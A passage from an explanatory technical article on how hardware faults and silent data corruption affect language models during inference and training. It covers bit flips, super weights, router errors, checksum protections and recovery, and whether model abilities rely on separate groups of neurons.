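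Models can also store their weights as small integers (quantisation). An eight-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so no bit flip can make it enormous, and Sun and colleagues found that quantised versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy when bits were flipped. But quantisation can reduce accuracy when there is no fault. When Huang and colleagues used eight-bit integers in one part of each Phi block, accuracy on BoolQ after a fault rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. On those figures, the change would improve average accuracy only if a fault struck more than about three runs in ten, which is far more often than real hardware fails. Developers who already quantise to save memory also get this protection.

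### How later blocks absorb an error

Huang and colleagues also compared faults in different transformer blocks, injecting each one while the model was producing its first token. All three models did worse when the fault was in the last three or four blocks than when it was in an earlier one, though in Phi the difference was only one or two points. Undamaged, Phi scores 85.2% on ARC, a test of school science. A fault in any of its first 29 blocks lowered that score by three to four points, to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and a fault in any of the last three lowered it by about five, to between 80.2% and 80.4%.

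Part of the reason is the rescaling step, usually called normalisation, before each attention and feed-forward part. One common version divides every number in a token's list by the root mean square of the list. Suppose the correct list is (1, −1, 1, −1), which this step leaves unchanged, and an error turns the first number into 2. The root mean square rises to 1.32 and the list becomes roughly (1.51, −0.76, 0.76, −0.76). The error in the first number has halved, but the other numbers now have smaller errors of their own. Unless the error occurs in the last block, later blocks then add new results to the running sum, computed largely from numbers that are still about right, and the original error becomes a smaller share of the total.

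Normalisation handles a huge error less well. If the first number becomes 1,000, the rescaled list is about (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002). The wrong number is back to a harmless size, but the correct ones are now close to zero. This may explain why studies of normalisation conflict. Chai and colleagues found it the most robust component of the models they tested. An error in its output changed the final result less than 2% of the time in most cases, compared with more than 18% for the output layer of one model. But *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xie and colleagues that components followed by normalisation are especially sensitive, because one large error distorts the statistics used for rescaling.

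For comparison, Li and colleagues studied older image networks. They found that faults in later layers did more harm than faults in earlier ones in two networks that used normalisation, while a third without it was about equally vulnerable across its layers.

The pattern doesn't hold for every language model. In Chai's experiments, the first block of Llama-3.2-3B was by far its most fragile, with an error rate close to 30%. The vulnerable blocks of GPT2-large were scattered throughout the network. An engineer who wanted to protect only the fragile blocks would have to find them separately for each model.

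The damage also depends on where in a block the fault occurs. The feed-forward part expands each token's list to several times its length and then compresses it again. In the last block, faults in the compressing step did the most damage and faults in the expanding step the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers and compression concentrates it. The compressing step is also the last one in the block, so its errors go straight into the running sum, with little computation left to correct them. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

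### The first token and a few later ones

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, its first token is normally the answer. On BoolQ, activation faults reduced average accuracy from 83.7% to 82.8% when they struck while the model was reading the question, and to 79.5% when they struck while it was producing the first token. Faults after that made no difference, because the model had already answered. The first token's sensitivity to faults is partly a product of the test format.

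In a longer answer, the first few tokens set the direction for the rest. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered less often from faults in early tokens than in later ones. In one mathematics problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth token, from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions the model still reached the right answer nearly every time, but at two, accuracy dropped by up to ten points. Huang and colleagues think these critical tokens are probably ones that carry the reasoning, such as a number used in a calculation, and that a word like "the" matters much less. They saw the same pattern in other problems but have no general way to predict which tokens are critical.

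Sun and colleagues describe a fault that turned a plus sign into a minus sign halfway through a solution. The later steps followed correctly from the wrong one, so the final answer was wrong. More often the model recovered. When it wrote out its reasoning, activation faults during the reasoning hardly changed its final accuracy, but a model told to give only the answer had no later steps where it could correct itself.

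Most of the wrong answers in Sun's experiments looked normal. At most about 1% of outputs contained repeated or meaningless text after an activation fault, and up to 13% did after a weight fault. A user would notice garbled text at once, but a fluent solution with one wrong sign looks like an ordinary mistake, and nothing in the text shows that a hardware fault caused it.

### Why a corrupted weight does more lasting harm

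Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. One matrix, *A*, holds the activations, with a row for each token. The other, *W*, holds the weights, and the product *Y* again has a row for each token. To find the entry in a given row and column of *Y*, the chip multiplies the numbers in that row of *A* by the numbers in that column of *W* and adds the results. A small example has two tokens and four weights:

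- *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1).
- *W* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 4).
- *Y* = *AW* has rows (2, 9) and (6, 7).

If a fault changes the first activation from 1 to 2, the first row of *Y* becomes (4, 10) and the second row stays correct. If a fault changes the last weight from 4 to 5, the rows become (2, 11) and (6, 8), and the second column is wrong for both tokens. In a real model, a wrong activation at first affects only one token, while a wrong weight can affect every token in the prompt at once.

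A corrupted weight also stays wrong for every later token. On HumanEval, the undamaged models averaged 42.4%. An activation fault during the reading of the prompt reduced accuracy to 40.2%, and a weight fault reduced it to 38.2%. When faults strike just as a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, activation faults do more damage, because they affect the answer directly while a wrong weight has only one token to act on.

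Some activations also last longer than one step. To save work, a model stores the results that its attention parts computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reuses them for each new token. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) found that fewer faults changed the output when they switched the cache off, so that the model recomputed everything at each step. In Huang's experiments, direct damage to the cache usually had a mild effect, lowering ARC scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but the effect depended heavily on the layer. Accuracy was 82.5% with faults in one layer of Phi's cache and 73.3% with faults in the next.

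### Super weights

An average over random faults can hide a few weights that the whole model depends on. Yu and colleagues had identified single weights whose removal makes a language model almost useless, which they called super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on five models in July 2026 (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*), using the positions that Yu's team had published. They set those weights to zero and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They also gave the models four-choice science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

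| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

In OLMo-1B, changing two of the 1.28 billion weights increased perplexity 3,663-fold. These weights are in the compressing step of the feed-forward part, where they produce an unusually large activation. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 different texts through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activations every time, which suggests that they are a fixed feature of the trained model. Each such weight is a single point of failure, so these models badly violate El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's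 condition for surviving any single crash, which requires that no one connection have too much influence.

Subramanian and colleagues then looked for super weights in five other models by picking the two largest weights in the compressing layers of each. Setting these weights to zero had almost no effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. Their evidence is weak, because Yu's team had found super weights by looking for large activations, and nobody applied that method to the five models.

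A random fault has only about a one in 640 million chance of hitting one of the two critical weights in OLMo-1B, but other single points of failure may be less rare. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small model, OPT-125M, each flipping about three in every ten thousand of the weights' bits at random. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) wrecked it. In representative cases, a single flip could cause the collapse on its own. The model stored its weights as eight-bit integers, so the limited range of small integers doesn't rule out such failures. Deliberately chosen flips can do far more harm than random ones, so an average over random faults doesn't show how well a model would withstand an attack.

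### Faults in a router

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This partly divides the model into compartments, since a damaged weight has no effect on a token if the router doesn't choose the expert that contains it. Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts version of Phi-3.5 with 41.9 billion weights and found that it lost less accuracy from weight faults than the ordinary version. On BoolQ, a weight fault while the model was reading the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 2.3. The benefit was much smaller for activation faults, since these corrupt numbers that the model is already using.

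Dividing a model into experts doesn't fully contain errors, because attention mixes information from all the tokens between one set of experts and the next. An error from one expert can therefore reach tokens that expert never processed and change which experts later routers choose for them. Sun and colleagues think this is why their mixture-of-experts model did slightly worse than an ordinary one on multiple-choice tests, although it did better on longer answers. Their multiple-choice result conflicts with Huang's. The two teams used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, so it's unclear how general either result is.

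The router is more sensitive to small errors because it turns continuous scores into a choice. If two experts score 2.01 and 2.00, an error of 0.02 can send the token to the wrong one. When Sun and colleagues injected weight faults only into routers during a translation task, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. In 47.4% of the trials where the choice changed, or about 37% of all trials, at least one word or word piece of the translation changed too. But a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 2.1%, so a different expert often does nearly as well. Huang and colleagues warn that a single router error can severely degrade the model's performance, but they add that random faults seldom hit routers, which hold less than 0.1% of the model's weights.

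### Checking the arithmetic

Repeating a computation can reveal a wrong value caused by a hardware fault, although the argument against containment assumes that nobody can recognise wrong values inside a network. The weights and the input determine what the chip should compute, so a second run gives a correct value to compare against, provided the same fault doesn't occur both times. A defective chip may repeat its mistake, in which case the second run has to use another chip. The comparison checks only the arithmetic, so every correct run can still reproduce a false statement that the model has learned.

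Doing every calculation twice roughly doubles the computation. A checksum adds less because it repeats the multiplication only for the column sums. In the example above, the columns of *A* add up to 4 and 3. Multiplying (4, 3) by *W* gives (8, 16), which should match the column totals of *Y*. It does, because 2 + 6 = 8 and 9 + 7 = 16. If the chip had computed the last entry as 5 instead of 7, the second total would have been 14 instead of 16, and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

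A similar check on the rows can locate the error. The rows of *W* add up to 3 and 4, and multiplying *A* by these sums gives 11 and 13, the correct row totals of *Y*. With the wrong entry, the second row would add up to 11 instead of 13. Since the totals of the second row and second column are both 2 too low, the error must be where they cross, and adding 2 corrects it. For two square matrices with *n* rows, the full product takes *n*³ multiplications and each check takes *n*².

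The column check can't detect a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. If the last weight is 5 instead of 4, the prediction for the second column is 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 19, and the second column of the wrong product also adds up to 11 + 8 = 19. The row check catches this fault, but only if the system saved the sums 3 and 4 while the weights were still correct, because any check of a model's memory needs some record of what it should contain.

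Real checksums also have to allow for rounding, which makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The usual formula for the permitted difference fails for large matrices in bfloat16, so Khosla instead measured the differences in about 80 million healthy rows and set a tolerance meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the checksum caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of Khosla's preset target of 90%. It caught none of the flips in the lowest fraction bits in 600 trials. Missing tiny errors may not matter much if the model masks them. But Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 machines already known to be faulty. Defective chips may therefore produce smaller errors than the large ones that dominate injection experiments.

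Checking every matrix product with checksums slowed models by about 6% to 13% in tests by Altenbernd and colleagues. They also tried a simpler check, which only tests whether each entry exceeds a mathematical maximum. The maximum is the length of the row from *A* times the length of the column from *W* (length is the square root of the sum of squares). For the last entry in the example, it is √10 × √17, or about 13, so the check would accept a wrong value of 5 but reject 32,768. In ordinary layers, this check detected 99% as many faults as checksums did, with 87% less overhead. In routers, it detected only 55% as many, because even a small error there can change the choice of expert. Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs.

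Li and colleagues used a related check in their image networks. They recorded the range of values that each layer normally produced, added a 10% margin and flagged any value outside it. This caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the network's answer. The designers had never specified a correct range for these values, but the range seen in normal operation was good enough to expose large errors.

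Huang and colleagues reduced the extra computation by applying checksums only where faults did the most harm, leaving out the steps that expand a token's list. The selected steps account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. Protecting them prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss from faults, depending on the model and task. The team estimated the saving from the number of operations and did not time a complete system.

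Another method tested was to generate the first token twice and restart if the two copies differed. This detected 82.20% of the harmful faults injected up to that point and increased the wait for the first token by 3.37%. To save time, the second attempt reuses the key-value cache from the first, so if a fault has damaged the cache, both attempts may produce the same wrong token, which is a common-mode failure. The method also suits only systems that always take the most probable token, because two fault-free runs with random sampling can disagree.

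When a check fails, the operator can rerun the computation if the fault was temporary, but has to reload a clean copy of the model if a weight is damaged. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) finds the damaged region by running the damaged model and a clean copy and comparing their internal activations. Without a clean copy, the method has to infer the location from how the damaged model responds to small disturbances. *Ekka*, an automated debugging system, uses a similar comparison to trace bugs in the software that serves a model to users. It compares the faulty software with a slower implementation that engineers already trust.

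## Hardware errors during training and whether the model recovers

A wrong activation during training can change the model itself, because each training step uses the activations to compute the weight updates. When a finished model answers a question, the same error affects only that request.

### How a passing error gets into the weights

A training step begins with a forward pass, which computes the model's activations and loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back to the first layer, computing a gradient for every weight. The gradients depend on the activations, so a wrong activation produces wrong gradients, and the update carries the error into the weights.

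A model with one weight *w* predicts *wa* from an activation *a*. If the correct answer is *y* and the loss is ½(*wa* − *y*)², the gradient is (*wa* − *y*)*a*. With *w* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *y* = 1, the gradient is −0.5, and a step of size *η* = 0.1 raises *w* to 0.55. If a fault changes *a* to 3 during that step, the gradient is 1.5 and *w* falls to 0.35. Even if the chip works perfectly from then on, the next step starts from 0.35.

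This tiny model recovers because each correct step moves *w* a tenth of the remaining distance towards its best value, 1. After 20 more steps, the gap between the damaged and undamaged runs has shrunk from 0.2 to about 0.02. A large network has many different sets of weights that work about equally well, so it can regain its performance but end up with different weights than it would have reached without the error.

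The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, can make an error last longer. Developers commonly use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, of recent gradients *g*, and *v*, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, typical settings give

*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m*/√*v*

After one enormous wrong gradient *g*, *m* is about 0.1*g* and √*v* is about 0.03|*g*|, so the weight's first jump is limited to roughly 3*η* however large *g* was. But *m* shrinks by only a tenth per step, so the weight keeps moving the wrong way for a while. *v* takes about 700 steps to halve, and correct gradients have less effect in the meantime.

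Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, produced an extreme case in a model with 60 million weights. One corrupted gradient made *v* infinite, so the updates fell to zero and training stalled. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, prevented this. However, if the length is infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by zero, so the step's work is lost and the weights move only by what is left in *m*.

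### How one machine's error reaches the others

In large training runs, each machine usually has a copy of the same model and processes a different share of the examples. The machines average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy. An error of size *e* in the gradient from one of *N* machines shrinks to *e*/*N*, but it affects all *N* copies. Infinity and NaN don't shrink, since any average that includes them is also infinite or NaN.

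Once a machine's faulty gradients are averaged with the others, every copy of the model ends up with the same wrong weights, so engineers can't detect the error by comparing copies. To catch it, they have to check each machine's gradients before the averaging.

### How often this happens

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its largest Gemini model every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on about 16,000 chips to silent data corruption.

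More recently, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 18 incidents on 13 faulty graphics chips (GPUs) in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN, so Meta's count of interruptions probably missed many events.

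Most of these errors seem to come from defective chips rather than cosmic rays. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and notes that some devices start failing only after months of use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. A defective chip may also produce errors very rarely. Lei's team trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run differed from the others.

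### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silently producing wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines then produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a hardware fault.

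An early error also alters everything computed after it, so it is hard to tell how much each new error contributes. The team therefore ran the experiment with three degrees of correction. In one version, they overwrote the faulty machine's result with the healthy one after every attention and feed-forward computation, so that every computation began with correct inputs. In another, they let errors build up during a training step and then copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one. In the last, they corrected nothing.

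Twelve of the 15 machines still showed errors with correction after every computation. On the worst machine, about 3% of attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. On ten of the 12, fewer than one in 60,000 were wrong. Some wrong outputs were off by a factor of more than a hundred.

Hardware errors had a modest effect on a whole training step. Ma and colleagues divided the length of the error in the gradient by the length of the correct gradient, and this ratio was 5.1% in the worst step on the worst machine.

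When nobody corrected the errors, the training loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Machines that made frequent errors drifted about as fast as machines that made few. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) then drives the paths apart. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, also found that the effect of errors depended strongly on the region of the loss surface and on how stable the training was.

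Weights that drift because of hardware errors don't necessarily make a model worse. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several question-answering tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and most of the faulty machines' models came within a point of that. They disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most about 6% of answers. Retraining on the healthy machine with the examples in a different order changed 6.7% of answers, so drift alone affected the answers no more than reordering the data did.

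On one machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero on CosmosQA. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the model had time to recover. The first machine produced normal models for two other tasks, so a single successful run does not show that a machine is safe.

To measure the errors, the team copied results between machines, which left the chips less busy and seems to have made errors less common. One machine rarely made errors when the team corrected every computation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they corrected only the weights.

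### Chips that keep making errors

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied how lasting hardware defects affect training, using 7,664 complete runs. They simulated faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 chip, recorded the resulting error patterns and replayed them while training two small GPT-2 models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal, which is about how much healthy runs differ from one another. The weights still never returned to the path they would have followed without faults. Faults in up to 1% of training steps did not measurably harm perplexity, but faults in 5% or more could. Faults that began early in training did more damage than those that began later.

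The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats. FP8 stores each number in only eight bits.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 had the most crashes but produced almost no models with hidden damage. A crash wastes time, but engineers notice it and can go back to a saved copy. FP8 may therefore be the safest format if the main worry is a bad model that looks normal.

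Perplexity can miss some damage. Several of the larger models with near-normal perplexity scored worse on a test built from children's books and on another on what pronouns refer to. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs, of the kind Ma's team measured by reshuffling the data.

Errors in activations or in the gradients passed back between layers did more harm than errors in the weight gradients, which did little. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging across GPUs, which dilutes a wrong weight gradient. Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, because the effects of a wrong activation reach other machines through the same average. A wrong activation can also corrupt the gradients of many weights at once, while a wrong weight gradient directly affects only its own weight.

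### Errors that show and errors that last

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared temporary errors in different parts of a transformer block. Its most surprising result concerns attention, which computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and attention outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

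Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 3 and scores 2 and 0. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 1.24. If a wrong query or key changes the first score to −1,000, the second token gets the entire share and the output is 3. The model now attends to the wrong token, but the output still looks ordinary. If a fault instead changes the first value from 1 to 1,000, the output jumps to about 881.

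Xia and colleagues trained two models with 124 and 135 million weights. In 1% of steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one component. They recorded the largest increase in loss during the run and the increase that remained at the end. Errors in the values and the feed-forward part caused large jumps in loss that faded over later steps without errors. Errors in queries and keys caused small jumps but left the largest increase at the end. Errors in the output of normalisation also left lasting damage. The pattern held in the larger model when faults were ten times rarer and when they were in a different layer.

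An engineer who watches only the loss would therefore notice many errors that training repairs by itself and miss some that it doesn't. Attention scores reveal faults better if they are measured before softmax, which hides their size. In Altenbernd's experiments, faults pushed the largest score, which normally changes smoothly, to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. Those faults hardly affected the final loss, however, and nearly all the measurable harm came from errors in the backward pass. The two teams used different kinds of fault, and Altenbernd's runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so their results aren't directly comparable.

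### Catching errors before the weights change

Xia's team used these findings to build a protection, also called TrainSDC. It computes every query and key twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. To catch other errors in the forward pass, it measures how much each attention or feed-forward part changes the size of the running sum. It then compares that change with the median on the other machines, which hold the same weights. If either check fails, TrainSDC discards the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights.

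In the backward pass, TrainSDC makes bit flips less harmful instead of detecting them. Gradients are usually tiny, so flipping an exponent bit often enlarges them, as it does with small weights. In bfloat16, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107, in which the bit worth 16 is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. TrainSDC multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵, which raises this code to 122. The bit worth 16 is now 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536. TrainSDC divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update, so gradients without bit flips have their usual effect.

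The protection slowed training by 1.65% on Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% on Qwen3-0.6B. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended with a perplexity less than 0.2 above normal. With only ten corrupted numbers per fault, nearly all the benefit came from the scaling. On Llama, scaling alone cut the final increase in loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003, while checking only queries and keys left it at 0.0169. Errors in gradients evidently caused most of the increase in that test.

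The check on the running sum misses most small faults. It detected 17 of 48 on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen, compared with 41 and 32 of the large ones. Xia and colleagues also assumed that faults were temporary and switched them off when repeating a step. But all 18 of ByteDance's production incidents came from chips with lasting defects. Such chips often err only occasionally, so repeating the work can still expose an error, but operators have to remove the chip to prevent further errors.

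### Redoing a step or going back to a checkpoint

The recovery method that takes the least computation is redoing the latest step. Altenbernd and colleagues did this whenever the size of the weight updates changed suddenly. After 10,000 steps, a model with 1.3 billion weights had a loss of 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults when the program redid the suspicious steps. Detection slowed training by about 1%. Without detection, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average, at fault rates far above those in real clusters. In Xia's tests, the same method repaired less than half of the damage from small faults, presumably because those faults did not change the updates sharply enough to be detected.

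If nobody notices the error in time, the operator has to return to a checkpoint saved before it occurred. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and an error enters the weights at step 4,300. If the operator finds it at step 4,310, returning to step 4,000 loses 310 steps. If the operator finds it at step 7,310, the checkpoints from steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 all contain the error, and returning to step 4,000 loses 3,310 steps. The operator also has to work out which checkpoint is the latest one without the error.

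When Zheng and colleagues injected hardware faults during training, monitoring the loss detected only 16% of them, after an average delay of 127 steps. Finding the defective chip can take more computation than redoing the lost training. For a chip that visibly disturbs the loss in one step out of a hundred, they estimate that retraining takes 0.11% of the computation of a full run and diagnosis takes 2.9%. At one step in ten thousand, diagnosis by the usual method of repeated reruns would take nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run.

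ByteDance has shortened the search for defective chips by making its training exactly repeatable. After a suspicious event, Zheng's system gives two halves of the cluster the same examples and compares fingerprints of the data passing between groups of layers. A mismatch identifies a group of machines to remove. Training then resumes within an hour from the last verified checkpoint, while engineers look for the defective chip separately. The system had found 40 defective chips by publication.

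Lei's team looks for errors continuously. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. The two results should match bit for bit, so the team compares their fingerprints to detect errors without an extra computation. These comparisons and occasional checksums together slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%.

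## Whether different abilities rely on separate parts of a model

Repeating a computation can expose a faulty chip but not a mistake the model has learned. The obvious remedy for a learned mistake is to find the part of the model responsible and switch it off. This does little other damage only if that part has a single function. One premise of the argument that faults can't be confined is that no part of the model has a single function.

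Neuroscientists have a standard test, called double dissociation, for whether two tasks rely on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one part must harm the first task and spare the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. Both results are needed. If damage ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact, arithmetic may just be more fragile. Finding a second place where damage ruins grammar and spares arithmetic rules out that explanation.

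In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) say that a network has functional modularity if it passes this test for two tasks. They distinguish functional modularity from two properties that people often take as evidence against it. In distributed coding, many neurons together represent one feature, such as an object's colour. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but removing one direction also removes part of the other two features. Knowing that a network has either property doesn't tell us whether damage could disrupt one task and spare another.

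### Neurons for four kinds of task

The largest test so far is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They gave 46 tasks to six open language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks fall into four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and 20 test formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how somebody feels after losing a competition.

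Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To measure a neuron's importance directly, one could run the model on the first prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value on the second, and see how far the model shifts from "are" towards "is". But Qwen2.5-32B alone has about 1.8 million neurons in its feed-forward parts, so repeating this for every neuron and every pair would take far too long. Han and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect for all the neurons at once:

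1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's two activations, *z* on the first and *z*′ on the second.
2. On the first prompt, take the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Compute the gradient of this lead with respect to each activation. A single backward pass does this for every neuron.
3. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient: importance = (*z* − *z*′) × gradient.
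4. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task and rank the neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the lead of "are" grows by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The neuron scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so changing its activation from 3 to 1 should cut the lead by about 0.8. A neuron that distinguishes the two nouns but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. The method assumes every effect is linear, so it is less accurate for large changes.

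For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Of the neurons selected for at least one of two tasks, an average of 12.9% were selected for both when the tasks came from the same domain, compared with 3.0% when they came from different domains.

They then tested the neurons' effects directly by replacing the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task. The replacement values were those neurons' activations on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the losses by domain, in percentage points.

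| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the average of 25.9. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce the average to about 19. For social reasoning, the gap between the two columns isn't statistically significant.

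Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Switching off its physical-reasoning neurons instead led it to the wrong conclusions, though its sentences were still well formed.

Two checks suggest that the grouping isn't due to shared vocabulary alone among tasks in the same domain. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, the groups matched the four domains much less closely than when they grouped them by shared neurons. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small, old model that could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Grouping by its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The separation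 between kinds of reasoning seems to appear only in models that can do the tasks.

### How far the separation depends on the method

The separation weakens when more than the top 0.1% of neurons are replaced. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 1% lowered scores by 29.0 points within a domain and 6.2 points outside it. Replacing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specialised, but many of the less important ones also serve other domains.

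The effect also depends on how a neuron is altered. Replacing an activation with its value from the opposite prompt gives the model wrong information, while switching off a suspect neuron only removes that neuron's contribution. When Han and colleagues set the top 0.1% of neurons for each domain in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, accuracy in that domain fell by only 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were below one point. Switching these neurons off is therefore fairly safe, but it leaves most of the ability in place, and a fault in that ability might survive.

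The replacement test may also miss some of what the domains share. The prompts "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same form, so a neuron that handles that form has nearly the same activation on both. Swapping one activation for the other changes almost nothing, even if the model can't do the sum without that neuron. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and the language neurons still mattered little for the other domains under that test.

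But that result covers only the neurons that attribution patching picked out. Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last token of the prompt and didn't score the attention parts, so their ranking can miss much of the processing a model does while reading a question, which every task requires. They found that only the language neurons were also common in the early layers, and suggest that language processing there prepares the question for the reasoning that follows. If so, an error in that early processing could affect every domain.

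### Two functions that share every neuron

Han and colleagues looked for modules made of whole neurons. Two functions can also be completely separate when every neuron serves both. Take a network with two neurons, in which function A depends on a value *a* and function B on a value *b*. The neurons' activations are

*n*₁ = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*

*n*₂ = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

and the next layer recovers the two values with

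*a* = 0.8*n*₁ + 0.6*n*₂

*b* = −0.6*n*₁ + 0.8*n*₂

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the activations are 1 and 2. Switching off the first neuron makes the next layer compute *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.6, and switching off the second gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.6. Either change disrupts both functions, so someone testing single neurons would conclude that the network has no modules.

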